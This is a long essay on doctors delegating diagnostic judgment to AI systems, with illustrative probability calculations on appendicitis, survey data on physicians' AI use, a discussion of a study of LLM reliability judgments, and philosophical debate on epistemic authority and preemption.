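# Delegating Judgment to AI Systems: Clinical Diagnosis and the Future of Human Expertise

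## Clinical decision support and how doctors depend on other sources

Clinical decision support is software that gives a health professional information or recommendations about a particular patient. Examples include a hospital records system that warns when two drugs interact and a program that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that answers questions in ordinary language, also counts when a doctor asks it about a particular patient. Doctors first used clinical decision support in the early 1970s. Most doctors in the United States now use AI in their work, mainly for reading and paperwork, and a smaller number use it to help diagnose patients.

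Suppose a young man comes to an emergency department with pain in the lower right of his abdomen. One doctor takes his history, presses on the abdomen, reads the blood count and concludes that he probably has appendicitis. Then she looks up the dose of an antibiotic. Her colleague, faced with the same patient, types the symptoms and the blood count into an LLM and asks what the man has. The output is appendicitis, and the colleague calls the surgeon.

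Both doctors relied on other sources. She took the dose from a drug database, which is a reference source. It holds general information, and she had to judge that the information applied to the patient. Her colleague adopted the system's verdict, a conclusion about the particular case ("This man has appendicitis"), and so let it weigh the evidence that she weighed herself. Epistemic delegation means letting another person or a system weigh the evidence on a question and adopting the conclusion it reaches. How much he delegated depends on what goes into a diagnosis.

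### How a doctor reaches a diagnosis

A diagnosis usually starts with the history, the patient's own account of what happened and in what order. The doctor then examines the patient, lists several possible explanations (the differential diagnosis), and orders tests to distinguish between them. At some point she commits to one because treatment has to start. In practice, she moves back and forth between these steps.

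*A Perspective from a Case Conference on Comparing the Diagnostic Process* (Harada, Shimizu and colleagues, 2020) describes a 71-year-old man who was admitted to a Japanese hospital short of breath, improved on treatment for a flare-up of his chronic lung disease, and went home after ten days. Three weeks after that first admission, he returned with diarrhea, insomnia and depression, able to drink but not to eat solid food. Taro Shimizu, a professor of diagnostic medicine who co-wrote the article, worked through the case on a whiteboard at a teaching conference. The trouble with solid food made him think first of the esophagus or a mass in the chest, but the scans made both unlikely. He then returned to the history and gave more weight to details that had looked minor: the symptoms involved several organs, the man had once had a headache, and he was taking only nine breaths a minute. Shimizu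 turned to hormones and the brain, and his leading diagnosis became adrenal failure originating in the pituitary or the hypothalamus. A very low morning cortisol level led to further hormone tests and the final diagnosis of pituitary dysfunction. The diarrhea and trouble swallowing disappeared once the man took replacement steroids.

Psychologists describe two modes of thought in diagnosis, a fast one that recognizes patterns and a slow one that checks them. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that experts move between the two. Working memory holds only about four chunks of information, Sánchez adds, which limits how many hypotheses a hurried doctor can compare. The review also cites an estimate that diagnostic errors in outpatient care affect about 5% of American adults each year, some 12 million people.

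Underneath the reasoning is a piece of arithmetic that doctors seldom write down. Pretest probability is how likely a disease is before the doctor takes a given finding or test result into account: if 20 of every 100 people who come in with this sort of pain have appendicitis, it is 20%. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a finding is in patients with the disease than in patients without it. The systematic review *Signs and symptoms of serious illness in adults with acute abdominal pain* gives a ratio of 10.62, from a single study, for the treating doctor's own impression that a patient has appendicitis, formed from history and examination alone. The two numbers combine through odds:

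odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 10.62 gives odds of about 2.66, or a probability of 73%. If the pretest probability is 2%, the same impression from the same doctor raises it only to about 18%. What a finding implies therefore depends on the patient. Most single findings are also weak evidence. In the same review, only 14 signs and symptoms met the reviewers' standard for ruling a serious cause of abdominal pain in or out, and neither intense pain nor a history of fever was among them.

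Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. Sánchez reports that a system that screens people with diabetes for retinal damage, without a specialist reading the images, had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in a trial of 900 people. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is the sensitivity divided by the share of people without the disease whom the test wrongly flags. For this system, that is 87.2% divided by 9.3%, or about 9.4.

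### Trust in other people's reasons

The doctor who examined the young man did this weighing herself, but she relied on others throughout. She did not run the trials behind the antibiotic dose or count the white cells. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued that anyone who knows much normally depends on others in this way. He begins by admitting that he believes many things for which he has no evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because of its carburetor, and that his irregular heartbeat is premature ventricular contraction. He believes the last of these, as patients do, because a doctor told him.

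In Hardwig's argument, the doctor has good reasons to believe that the heartbeat is harmless or harmful. The patient lacks those reasons and might not understand them, but he has good reasons to think that the doctor has them. Hardwig holds that this is enough to make the patient's belief rational, and that a patient who insisted on judging for himself would often end up with a worse belief. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, recounts Hardwig's point that a person can collect the evidence himself for some beliefs, but the world is too large and his time and intellect too limited to do so for most of them. Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's best-known example is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for the whole experiment.

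Hardwig's claim that he has *no* evidence is disputable, because a competent doctor's word is itself some indirect evidence about the heart. His main point still stands, since the patient lacks the reasons that persuaded the doctor. Every doctor depends on something outside his own head, so nobody can object to the colleague with the LLM merely for doing so. An objection has to concern what the colleague depended on, or which part of the work he gave up. In Hardwig's cases, someone along the chain has the reasons and understands them, but this may not carry over to software.

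### From textbooks to language models

For most of medicine's history, doctors who needed an outside source turned to a textbook or a senior colleague. Online references then put regularly updated summaries on the ward computer, and UpToDate, the best known of them in the United States, became the usual place for many doctors to look. A doctor can look up the causes of abdominal pain in UpToDate but still has to work out which one fits the patient.

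Programs that attempt a diagnosis are older than the web. The survey *Biomedical Informatics for Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems* dates the first clinical ones to 1971, when the surgeon F. T. de Dombal's group at Leeds University built AAPhelp to diagnose acute abdominal pain. The group had recorded how often each symptom occurred in past patients with each of a handful of diseases, and the program combined those frequencies with the pretest probabilities, using the same rule as in the appendicitis example. Such programs could help because diagnoses of acute abdominal pain were often wrong. According to *Impact of Clinical Experience and Diagnostic Performance in Patients*, earlier investigators had found correct diagnoses in 40 to 73% of cases, and the best result with structured forms, mathematical models or computer aid was 91.8%.

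In the 1970s, Stanford's MYCIN applied several hundred if-then rules to bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics. A doctor who doubted the advice could call up the rules behind it. INTERNIST-1, developed at the University of Pittsburgh in the same decade, covered all of internal medicine and scored a patient's findings against stored profiles of several hundred diseases. Neither program entered routine practice. Both needed someone to examine the patient, choose the findings that mattered and type them in, which was slow and left much of the diagnosis to the person using the program.

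The same difficulty arose at the Tokyo conference decades later. Alongside Shimizu, the organizers tested Isabel, a program that turns keywords into a list of possible diagnoses. Eighty doctors in the audience chose the keywords: respiratory discomfort, fatigue, nausea and dysphagia (difficulty swallowing). Isabel's main suggestions included heart disease, lymphoma and iron-deficiency anemia, but no hormonal disorder. When the doctors left out "dysphagia", for which nobody had found a physical cause, adrenal insufficiency appeared on the list. This was one unusual case and one program of its time, so it doesn't show how accurate current systems are. But someone had to decide that the swallowing trouble was misleading, which the program could not do.

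Other tools had narrower uses. Computer-aided detection software marks suspected abnormalities on a medical image or live video, such as a possible tumor on a mammogram or a polyp during a colonoscopy. A risk score turns a few findings into a number. The Alvarado score for appendicitis, which a doctor can work out on paper, adds up points for symptoms, signs and blood results. Researchers have since trained neural networks, programs that learn patterns from past cases, for the same task. *WSES project on decision support systems based on artificial neural networks*, a review of AI in emergency surgery, cites a comparison by Park and Kim in which three networks built from the data of 801 patients were 97.8 to 99.8% accurate, compared with 72.2% for the Alvarado score. Because these near-perfect results come from one set of patients, they need to be repeated in other hospitals before anyone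 relies on them. Using a network also means giving up a score that a doctor can check at a glance.

LLMs removed both the typing problem and the narrowness, because a doctor can paste in a whole case in her own words and ask anything about it. The Miami Herald reports that UpToDate, one of the older references, now has a chatbot interface and that OpenAI has introduced ChatGPT for Clinicians. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes doctors as often bypassing the hospital IT departments that traditionally decide which software enters the clinic. At NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, clinicians were already using the most popular tool, OpenEvidence, on their own before the system formally adopted it, according to Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026).

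### How many doctors use AI, and for what

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest professional body of US doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reports that 72% of those who answered the question named at least one use of AI, up from 38% in 2023. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, but that figure includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered, so 72% is the fair comparison with 2023. The rise is steep, though doctors reported their own use and the AMA lengthened its list of possible uses in 2026.

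What they use it for matters more here than the total.

| Use of AI in practice (AMA) | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans, progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts, visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
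| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Looking things up grew fastest, and paperwork fills most of the other rows. About one doctor in six reported using AI to help with a diagnosis, up from one in eight two years before. (Most of the doctors in the survey also worry, at least mildly, that AI will cost the profession some of its skill.)

OpenEvidence, the tool that spread through NYU Langone, is an LLM service that answers clinicians' questions with links to journal articles and guidelines. It is free to US clinicians and funded by advertising. The company claims that 65% of US doctors use it, a figure that Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026) notes is self-reported. The company's figures for daily use conflict. In a press release on March 12, 2026, it claimed that a majority of practicing US physicians used the tool daily (OpenEvidence, 2026). An AMA article published the same day, *More than 80%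 of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026), quoted the company's estimate as 40%.

Better figures come from a study that researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital published in *JAMA* in October 2026. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly users, including nurse practitioners and physician assistants, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* gives the number of physicians over the whole period as 556,200. Infobae's *La herramienta de IA que muchos médicos estadounidenses están utilizando* (2026) relays the company's claim of roughly 650,000 US doctors in April 2026 alone, which is hard to reconcile with that figure, though the two counts may define a doctor differently. The company supplied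 the study's data and employs three of the co-authors, so the study is not fully independent.

The researchers used an LLM to sort the queries by purpose. Among physicians' queries, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, including 33.1% about treatment and management and 13.9% about diagnosis. Doctors often asked about fields other than their own, where they are least able to judge the answer. About 70% of surgeons' queries were of this kind. The share for diagnosis varies with the tool. KevinMD's *Doctors using AI are not being replaced by it* (2026) puts it at roughly 40% of AI searches at another reference service. Exame reports that OpenEvidence received over 42 million queries in September 2026. Even at 13.9%, nearly six million of them would have been about diagnosis.

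Nobody has reported how many of those six million were requests for a judgment. "Which diseases cause a low respiratory rate?" and "What does this man have?" are both questions about diagnosis, and a question about treatment can delegate as much judgment as either. The company states in its legal notice, as Infobae reports, that the service is not meant as a diagnostic platform or a substitute for professional judgment, but its founder, Daniel Nadler, said in the March press release that doctors come to it "to make a high-stakes clinical decision about a patient." Research on the questions doctors actually ask has only begun. For *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 620 of them from physicians in 30 specialties. They point out that evaluators had until then tested these tools largely on hypothetical or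 exam-style questions.

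## How a verdict differs from a reference entry

The answers to "Which diseases cause a low respiratory rate?" and "What does this man have?" may both be a paragraph long and link to the same articles, so a doctor can't tell from their appearance how much judgment she has delegated. That depends on which parts of the diagnosis she still has to do herself.

### The steps of a diagnostic judgment

The doctor who diagnosed the young man with appendicitis made at least seven decisions, although she probably made several of them at once and wrote none of them down:

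1. Framing the question. She could ask whether he has appendicitis or, more broadly, why his abdomen hurts.
2. Choosing which findings count. Perhaps he also has a mild rash and slept badly, and she leaves both out.
3. Estimating the base rate, meaning how common appendicitis is among patients like him. This gives her the pretest probability.
4. Weighing the findings. Each one has a likelihood ratio, whether or not she knows the number.
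5. Allowing for overlap. Two findings with a common cause are weaker evidence than two unrelated ones.
6. Setting the threshold for action, or how probable appendicitis has to be before she calls the surgeon.
7. Committing. She writes "appendicitis" in the chart and acts on it.

*How do physicians decide to treat* describes doctors as often judging both the likelihood of disease and the balance of benefit and harm intuitively. The arithmetic below separates decisions that intuition combines, to show how much each one changes the answer. It is therefore not a description of how doctors think.

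### One patient, several probabilities

Suppose that the young man has two signs. His abdominal muscles tighten when the doctor presses on them (guarding), and the pain jumps when she lets go (rebound tenderness). Say that guarding has a likelihood ratio of 4, rebound tenderness has a ratio of 3, and 20% of patients like him have appendicitis. These numbers are only illustrative. If the doctor starts from odds of 0.25 (20%) and simply multiplies,

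0.25 × 4 × 3 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 75%.

The doctor can multiply the ratios like this only if the two signs are independent both among patients with appendicitis and among patients without it. They probably aren't, because both come from irritation of the lining of the abdomen. Suppose guarding occurs in 80 of 100 patients with appendicitis and 20 of 100 patients with some other cause of pain, a ratio of 4. Rebound tenderness occurs in 75 and 25, a ratio of 3. If the signs were independent within each group, 60 of the appendicitis patients and 5 of the others would have both, a combined ratio of 12. But if the signs tend to occur together, so that 72 of the appendicitis patients and 15 of the others have both, the combined ratio is only 4.8. Once the doctor has found guarding, rebound tenderness then multiplies the odds by 1.2 instead of 3, and the probability of appendicitis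 is 55%.

Each sign's ratio is the same in both versions, so a doctor who looked up the two ratios separately, even in the best reference available, could not tell from them whether the answer was 75% or 55%. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* makes the general point with the example of a doctor who uses a patient's temperature and a lab test to diagnose an infection. Unless the two are independent in this sense, she needs records that give temperature, lab result and infection status for the same patients.

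Overlap also changes how well a sign detects the disease. In the example, rebound tenderness occurs in 75% of all appendicitis patients, but in 90% of those who have guarding and only 15% of those who don't. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same pattern, in which the second of two positively dependent tests detects a larger share of cases among people who tested positive on the first and a smaller share among those who tested negative.

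Independence is not usually a reasonable assumption in clinical practice, according to *MetaBayesDTA*, which describes software for pooling studies of test accuracy. *Optimising classification of Parkinson's disease* reports an exception. The researchers wanted to combine a smell test with questionnaires on sleep, anxiety and depression, so they first checked how strongly the tests' likelihood ratios were correlated. They found coefficients between −0.03 and 0.07 and concluded that they could multiply the ratios. Because they reported this decision, readers can disagree with it.

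The base rate matters even more. In a general practice, where most abdominal pain passes on its own, perhaps 5% of patients like this one have appendicitis. The same two signs then give these results:

| Base rate | How the doctor combines the signs | Odds of appendicitis | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | As independent | 3.0 | 75% |
| 20% | Allowing for overlap | 1.2 | 55% |
| 5% | As independent | 0.63 | 39% |
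| 5% | Allowing for overlap | 0.25 | 20% |

The patient and the findings are the same in every row. "Probable appendicitis" fits the first two rows equally well, and a system that assumed an emergency department would give that diagnosis to a patient in a general practice, where it is wrong. An LLM may not do any such calculation, but a doctor who acts on its output acts as if one of the rows were correct, without knowing which.

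### From a probability to a decision

A doctor who knows the probability still has to decide whether it is high enough to act on. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes this threshold as the link between evidence, which comes in degrees, and a yes-or-no decision. According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced the idea to medicine in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975.

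Their reasoning is short. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease. Let the benefit be how much better off a patient with the disease is if the doctor treats him, and the harm be how much worse off a patient without the disease is if she treats him. Treatment is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

*p* × benefit > (1 − *p*) × harm

Rearranged, this gives the treatment threshold:

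*p* > harm / (harm + benefit)

If an unnecessary operation is as bad as a necessary one is good, the threshold is 50%. The emergency doctor should call the surgeon whether her probability is 75% or 55%. At 39%, the result for the general practice with independent signs, she should not. Changing the base rate reversed the decision, with no change in the patient. (The formula assumes that she has no further test to order. In reality she would probably send him for a scan.)

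If missing appendicitis is three times as bad as operating for nothing, the threshold falls to 25%, and a 39% probability is enough to operate. The only difference is how someone values a burst appendix against an unnecessary operation, since the man's abdomen is again unchanged.

Thresholds in medicine vary widely for this reason. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with a suspicious lump in the lung. Malaria kills quickly, and doctors may treat it even when it is not very probable. With the lump, they want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before they start chemotherapy.

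Patients differ too. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, complain that the original formula did not explicitly include the values of the person deciding. They add a term for how much that person minds the harm of treatment compared with the disease. Their example is a patient who has had a blood clot and must decide whether to stay on an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents further clots but can cause serious bleeding. In their version for this kind of decision, the patient should take the drug if

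risk of another clot > relative weight of a bleed × risk of a bleed / share of clots prevented

Suppose an anticoagulant prevents 80% of clots and causes a serious bleed in 4% of patients. A patient who minds a bleed as much as a clot should take it if his risk of another clot exceeds 5%. A patient who minds a bleed twice as much should take it only if his risk exceeds 10%. If both have a 7% risk, the first should take the drug and the second should not, and no medical evidence would change that. A system that prints "continue anticoagulation" for both has made a value judgment for the second patient without asking him.

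A diagnosis can contain a threshold even when nobody mentions treatment. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* extends the idea to decisions such as referring a patient or telling him he has an untreatable disease. When a system prints "appendicitis" instead of "possible appendicitis, 55%", it has in effect applied a cut-off, and the doctor usually can't see where it is.

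### Which steps each source takes over

The sources a doctor consults differ in how many of the seven steps they leave to her. The table shows which steps she usually does herself when she follows each source as intended.

| Step | Textbook | Guideline | Risk score | LLM answer about a patient, with citations | Bare diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor | Mostly doctor | Mostly doctor |
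| Choosing findings | Doctor, from a list | Guideline | Score | Doctor enters them, LLM selects | Doctor enters them, system selects |
| Base rate | Doctor | Often guideline | Score | LLM, often unstated | System |
| Weighing findings | Doctor | Guideline | Score | LLM, partly explained | System |
| Overlap | Doctor | Guideline, seldom stated | Score, if its makers fitted the weights together | LLM, seldom stated | System |
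| Threshold | Doctor | Guideline | Score, if it has a cut-off | LLM, if it recommends an action | System |
| Committing | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor, with one answer in front of her | Doctor accepts or rejects |

A textbook leaves nearly all of the judgment to the doctor. *Conceptualization of category-oriented likelihood ratio* points out that traditional medical books list the signs of a disease without indicating how much weight each one deserves. A student learns from such a book that frequent and painful urination support a diagnosis of urinary tract infection, but not how strongly they support it or how likely an infection is if one of them is absent. References that print likelihood ratios help with the weighing, but the doctor still has to estimate the base rate and usually has to account for overlap between the signs herself.

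Guidelines and scores take over much more, so one could object that doctors have been delegating judgment for decades and that an LLM is just the latest way to do it. This objection is largely right. A guideline's writers decide which findings matter and how probable a disease must be before a doctor treats it, often using decision analysis of the kind described above. A doctor who follows their recommendation delegates those steps to them, and she can't always check their work either. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that many guidelines on blood clots call a five-year risk of recurrence above 30% high, 15% intermediate and 3% or less low, and that it is unclear how anyone calculated these cut-offs.

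The Wells score leaves part of the assessment to the doctor. Doctors use it to estimate the likelihood of a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, before they order a scan. It gives fixed points for a fast heart rate, recent surgery, coughing up blood and a few other items. It also gives three points if the doctor considers every other diagnosis less likely than an embolism. This judgment carries as much weight as any other item in the score, and the doctor can see its effect by adding up the points without it.

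Guidelines and scores are also public and fixed. Thousands of doctors apply the same cut-off, so one that is too high will produce missed cases in many hospitals, and researchers can find and correct the error. An LLM weighs the young man's findings only in a single output that one doctor reads. It may give too much weight to rebound tenderness in his case and make a different mistake with the next patient, and nobody will compare the two outputs.

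Citations let a doctor check only part of an AI system's answer about a patient. They support the general premises, such as a study's finding that guarding had a likelihood ratio of 4 for appendicitis, and she can check those as she would check a textbook. But no article gives the probability that this particular patient has appendicitis. The system has to infer that from the premises, and it may use the wrong base rate even when all its references are good.

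### Whether a language model weighs anything

The table is based on the assumption that an LLM weighs the findings it receives. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, and his colleagues deny this. Their main experiment concerns news sites rather than patients, but it is useful here because it compares both the judgments people and LLMs reach and how they reach them.

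Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable, without defining "reliable" or giving examples. The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites for credibility.

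The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on the reliable ones, of which Llama 4 Maverick wrongly rejected 35% and GPT-4o mini 32%. All six models wrongly rejected right-leaning outlets more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues attribute this to associations in the training data, where extremist language and misinformation often occur together, rather than to political preference.

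They then gave the models only the web address of each outlet. Gemini's F1 score, a measure between 0 and 1 that falls with both false alarms and misses, dropped only from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's dropped from 0.79 to 0.77. Most of the agreement with the experts did not require reading the page. A medical equivalent would be a system that names the right disease nearly as often from the patient's age and main complaint as from the full record. It would sensibly be using the base rate, but the doctor would wrongly assume that it had also used everything else she typed in.

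To compare the models with people, the researchers recruited 50 Italian adults with no training in assessing news. Each chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at six Italian news sites, read up to two articles on each and decided whether the site was reliable. Software agents running on another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, followed the same procedure. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first, but the agents consistently put transparency about ownership among their top three criteria, while people rarely chose it and cared more about manipulative language and professional writing. The agents also rejected 77% of the sites that people considered reliable.

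It is hard to conclude from this that only the people exercised judgment. The participants' verdicts bore no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's, and the agents' preference for ownership transparency is closer to what professional fact-checkers do. Both groups ranked accuracy first, which Loru and colleagues took as a likely sign of deliberation in people and of learned word associations in the model. That shared ranking can't by itself support the difference. The researchers' other evidence about the models' reasoning, which they call indirect, consists of keywords the models produced when asked to explain themselves.

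The study compared people and agents on only 27 Italian sites, and all its models date from 2024 or early 2025, well behind the ones doctors use now. The "expert ratings" it uses as a benchmark also differ less from automated judgment than their name suggests. According to *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, NewsGuard's staff score each site on nine weighted criteria, and researchers usually count a total below 60 out of 100 as unreliable. A human expert checks the criteria, but a formula with fixed weights and a cut-off produces the verdict, much as the Wells score does.

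Later accounts of the paper made stronger claims than the paper itself. The paper says the models "may rely" on word associations and statistical expectations. Sapienza University's announcement, *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, states that they do rely on such associations and not on critical reasoning, and warns that people are delegating "the very structure of judgement" along with the search for information. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi writes that a person checks a doubtful headline by comparing it with known facts, the source's record and how events usually unfold, and that LLMs can do none of this. He also describes the experiment as involving 50 people and six LLMs, although the researchers ran the people's procedure on only one LLM.

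*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument, which is theoretical. It divides judgment into seven stages and argues that people and LLMs differ at every one. On this account, people start from perception, draw on experience, reason about causes, notice when they are unsure, and can decline to judge. An LLM starts from text, draws on statistical patterns in language, and has to produce some output. It chooses one likely word after another and has no separate mechanism for checking whether the resulting sentence is true. The paper calls it "epistemia" when plausible language takes the place of evaluating evidence, so that the user feels she knows something without having judged it.

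In a magazine article, Quattrociocchi imagines a doctor who has read millions of patient reports and can say exactly how a diagnosis usually sounds, but has never seen or touched a body. Most patients would lose confidence in him as soon as they found out.

They might regain it if they saw his results. On the rival view, a source of verdicts should be judged by how often it is right in similar cases. People rely on a thermometer without asking whether it understands fever. De Dombal's 1971 program for abdominal pain only combined frequencies, and the sensible test was whether it diagnosed patients correctly. Defenders of this view can add that the doctor in the story has a colleague. Someone did examine the young man before typing his findings into the LLM, so the physical contact that Quattrociocchi finds missing did take place, though it was hers and not the system's.

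Some of the seven differences also look measurable. An LLM must produce text, but that text can be "these findings do not settle the diagnosis", and researchers can test whether the LLM says this in the cases where it should. If it does, it matters little in practice whether the system was really unsure.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues, however, hold that epistemia "does not depend on error rates" and persists even when every answer is correct, because the user has still skipped the evaluation. As an objection to all users, this is too broad, since Hardwig's patient also skips the evaluation when he believes what his doctor tells him about his heartbeat, and he is better off for it. The objection is much stronger when the user is the doctor. The patient's trust made sense because he had good reason to think she had weighed the evidence. If she adopted an LLM's output, and Quattrociocchi and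 colleagues are right that LLMs do not weigh evidence, then nobody weighed it.

Even if an AI system's good track record is enough to justify adopting its verdict without knowing the reasons, the steps behind the verdict still matter, because the track record comes from particular patients. A system that did well where 20% of patients had appendicitis may have that base rate built into its verdicts. It will then diagnose appendicitis far too often in a general practice, where the condition is much rarer. A doctor who knows which base rate the system assumed can predict these errors, but one who knows only its accuracy will not discover them until they occur.

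### A difference of kind or of degree

A verdict differs in kind from a reference entry because only the verdict is about the patient. A doctor may delegate more or less of her judgment when she uses either one. Three tests help to show how much: whether the output is specific to the case, whether she can reconstruct it, and whether she can revise it when a new finding arrives.

The verdict "This man has appendicitis" is a claim about one patient, whereas a textbook's list of causes of abdominal pain is written without reference to him. Guidelines and scores fall between these. A guideline recommends a treatment for everyone who meets certain conditions, and the doctor has to decide whether her patient does. A score gives him the same number as anyone else with the same points. She may know that he takes steroids, which can mask the signs of an inflamed abdomen, but the score has no item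 for this. An LLM can take the steroids into account if she mentions them. Its output is more specific to the case, which is an advantage over a score but leaves her less to do.

Reconstructing an output means being able to get from the findings to the conclusion by steps that one can inspect. A doctor can do this with the Wells score in half a minute. She can't do it with a neural network trained on past patients, even though its output is also just a number, so the difficulty did not begin with LLMs. An LLM can print a chain of reasons, and she can check whether they are true and whether they support the conclusion. That is worth something. But she can't assume that the printed reasons produced the conclusion, and a persuasive chain may leave out the base rate altogether. (Regulators in the United States ask a similar question, whether a health professional can independently review the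 basis for a recommendation, when they decide which software to treat as a medical device.)

A bare diagnosis is least adequate when it has to be revised. In principle, a diagnosis is never finished. *Clinical Predictive Modeling of Heart Failure* describes it as a series of steps, each of which uses new evidence to update the probability from the step before. This updating matters most for conditions such as acute heart failure, in which no single symptom is specific to the condition.

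Suppose an ultrasound of the young man's abdomen comes back normal, a result with a likelihood ratio of 0.2 for appendicitis. A doctor who had put the probability of appendicitis at 75% multiplies her odds of 3 by 0.2 and gets 0.6, or about 38%. One who had put it at 55% gets about 20%. If the threshold for operating is 25%, the surgeon should still operate in the first case but not in the second. A doctor who has only the word "appendicitis" knows that the scan makes the diagnosis less likely, but without a starting probability she cannot calculate whether it is now below the threshold.

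If a scan result arrives after an LLM has answered "appendicitis", the doctor can enter the result and ask again. If the output is still "appendicitis", either the scan made little difference or the system didn't use it, and these call for opposite responses. If the output changes to "gastroenteritis", she has a new verdict but is no better able to judge the next finding. It would help if the system also gave a probability, along with the base rate and findings behind it. She could then see, for instance, that the system had already counted an earlier ultrasound, and avoid counting much the same evidence twice.

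## When it is reasonable to adopt an AI system's verdict

The colleague who called the surgeon because of an LLM's output can argue that if the LLM is right about abdominal pain more often than he is, he will make fewer mistakes by adopting its verdicts, whether or not he understands them, than by relying on his own judgment. The doctor who examined the young man might answer that she noticed things that nobody had entered into the LLM. Philosophers debated this question about human experts before anyone applied it to AI. They ask what a person should do with her own reasons once she learns what a better-placed source has concluded.

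### Replacing one's own reasons

An epistemic authority is a source in a much better position than the user to reach the truth in some domain. A slight advantage is not enough. For example, according to *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger's (2022) survey of the debate, someone who is right 80% of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. A source can also lose its authority, as when a doctor who used to give sensible advice tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. The patient should then stop treating the doctor as an authority.

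The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that a person should treat someone as an authority when she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what he believes than by working it out herself. More controversially, Zagzebski claims that the fact that the authority believes something is a reason that "replaces my other reasons" instead of just adding to them. This view is called preemption.

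Suppose the doctor leans toward gastroenteritis because the young man vomited before the pain began and two of his housemates are ill. An authority then concludes that he has appendicitis. If Zagzebski is right, the doctor should believe this too, and only because the authority does. Zagzebski distinguishes replacing a reason from ignoring it, so the doctor need not forget that the housemates are ill, but their illness no longer counts for or against the diagnosis.

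Zagzebski's main argument comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz and concerns track records. Suppose the authority is right in 90% of cases and the doctor in 80%. If she always adopts the authority's verdict, she will be right in 90%. If she departs from it in a tenth of cases, choosing them no better than at random, she will be right in 80% of that tenth and 90% of the rest, or 89% overall. Raz concludes that she can reach the authority's level only by letting its judgment preempt hers altogether.

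This is hard to reject when the person knows nothing relevant, and Jäger is one of the critics who accept preemption in some such cases. But a doctor is not a layperson, and she would seldom depart from an authority at random. How much she knows depends on the question. A surgeon who asks OpenEvidence about another field, as surgeons often do, may be much closer to a layperson.

### Weighing the verdict with other reasons

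Most of Zagzebski's critics hold some form of the total evidence view, on which a person should weigh an authority's verdict together with their own reasons, even when the verdict carries great weight.

Critics' most direct objection to preemption is that authorities don't know everything. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who once trained as a pilot. His instructor asked him to plan a long flight, and Bocheński calculated that he should pass the first point at 9,500 feet. The instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, gave no reason and took off. Bocheński eventually followed. Jäger thinks the story suggests that the instructor had never considered Bocheński's reasons, which may have been good. The story also shows the appeal of preemption, since the instructor knew the route by heart and few people would advise a trainee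 to overrule him.

Jennifer Lackey, another critic, points out that people raised among extremists will sincerely judge extremist leaders to be their best guides to the truth. Under preemption, they would then have to discard whatever reasons they have for doubt. Jäger answers that such leaders are not authorities if an authority must actually be in a better position, but he concedes that this does not help people who choose the wrong one. A doctor has the same difficulty if her hospital buys a poor system and everyone around her praises it. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, Lackey (2016) argues that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with them.

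Preemption looks strangest when the authority agrees with the person. Suppose a doctor already suspects appendicitis because of the patient's guarding, and the authority reaches the same verdict. Preemption requires her to stop basing her belief on the guarding. Katherine Dormandy argues that the guarding and the authority's verdict together support the diagnosis better than the verdict alone. And if the authority turns out to be a fraud, a doctor who kept relying on the guarding still has a reason for her diagnosis.

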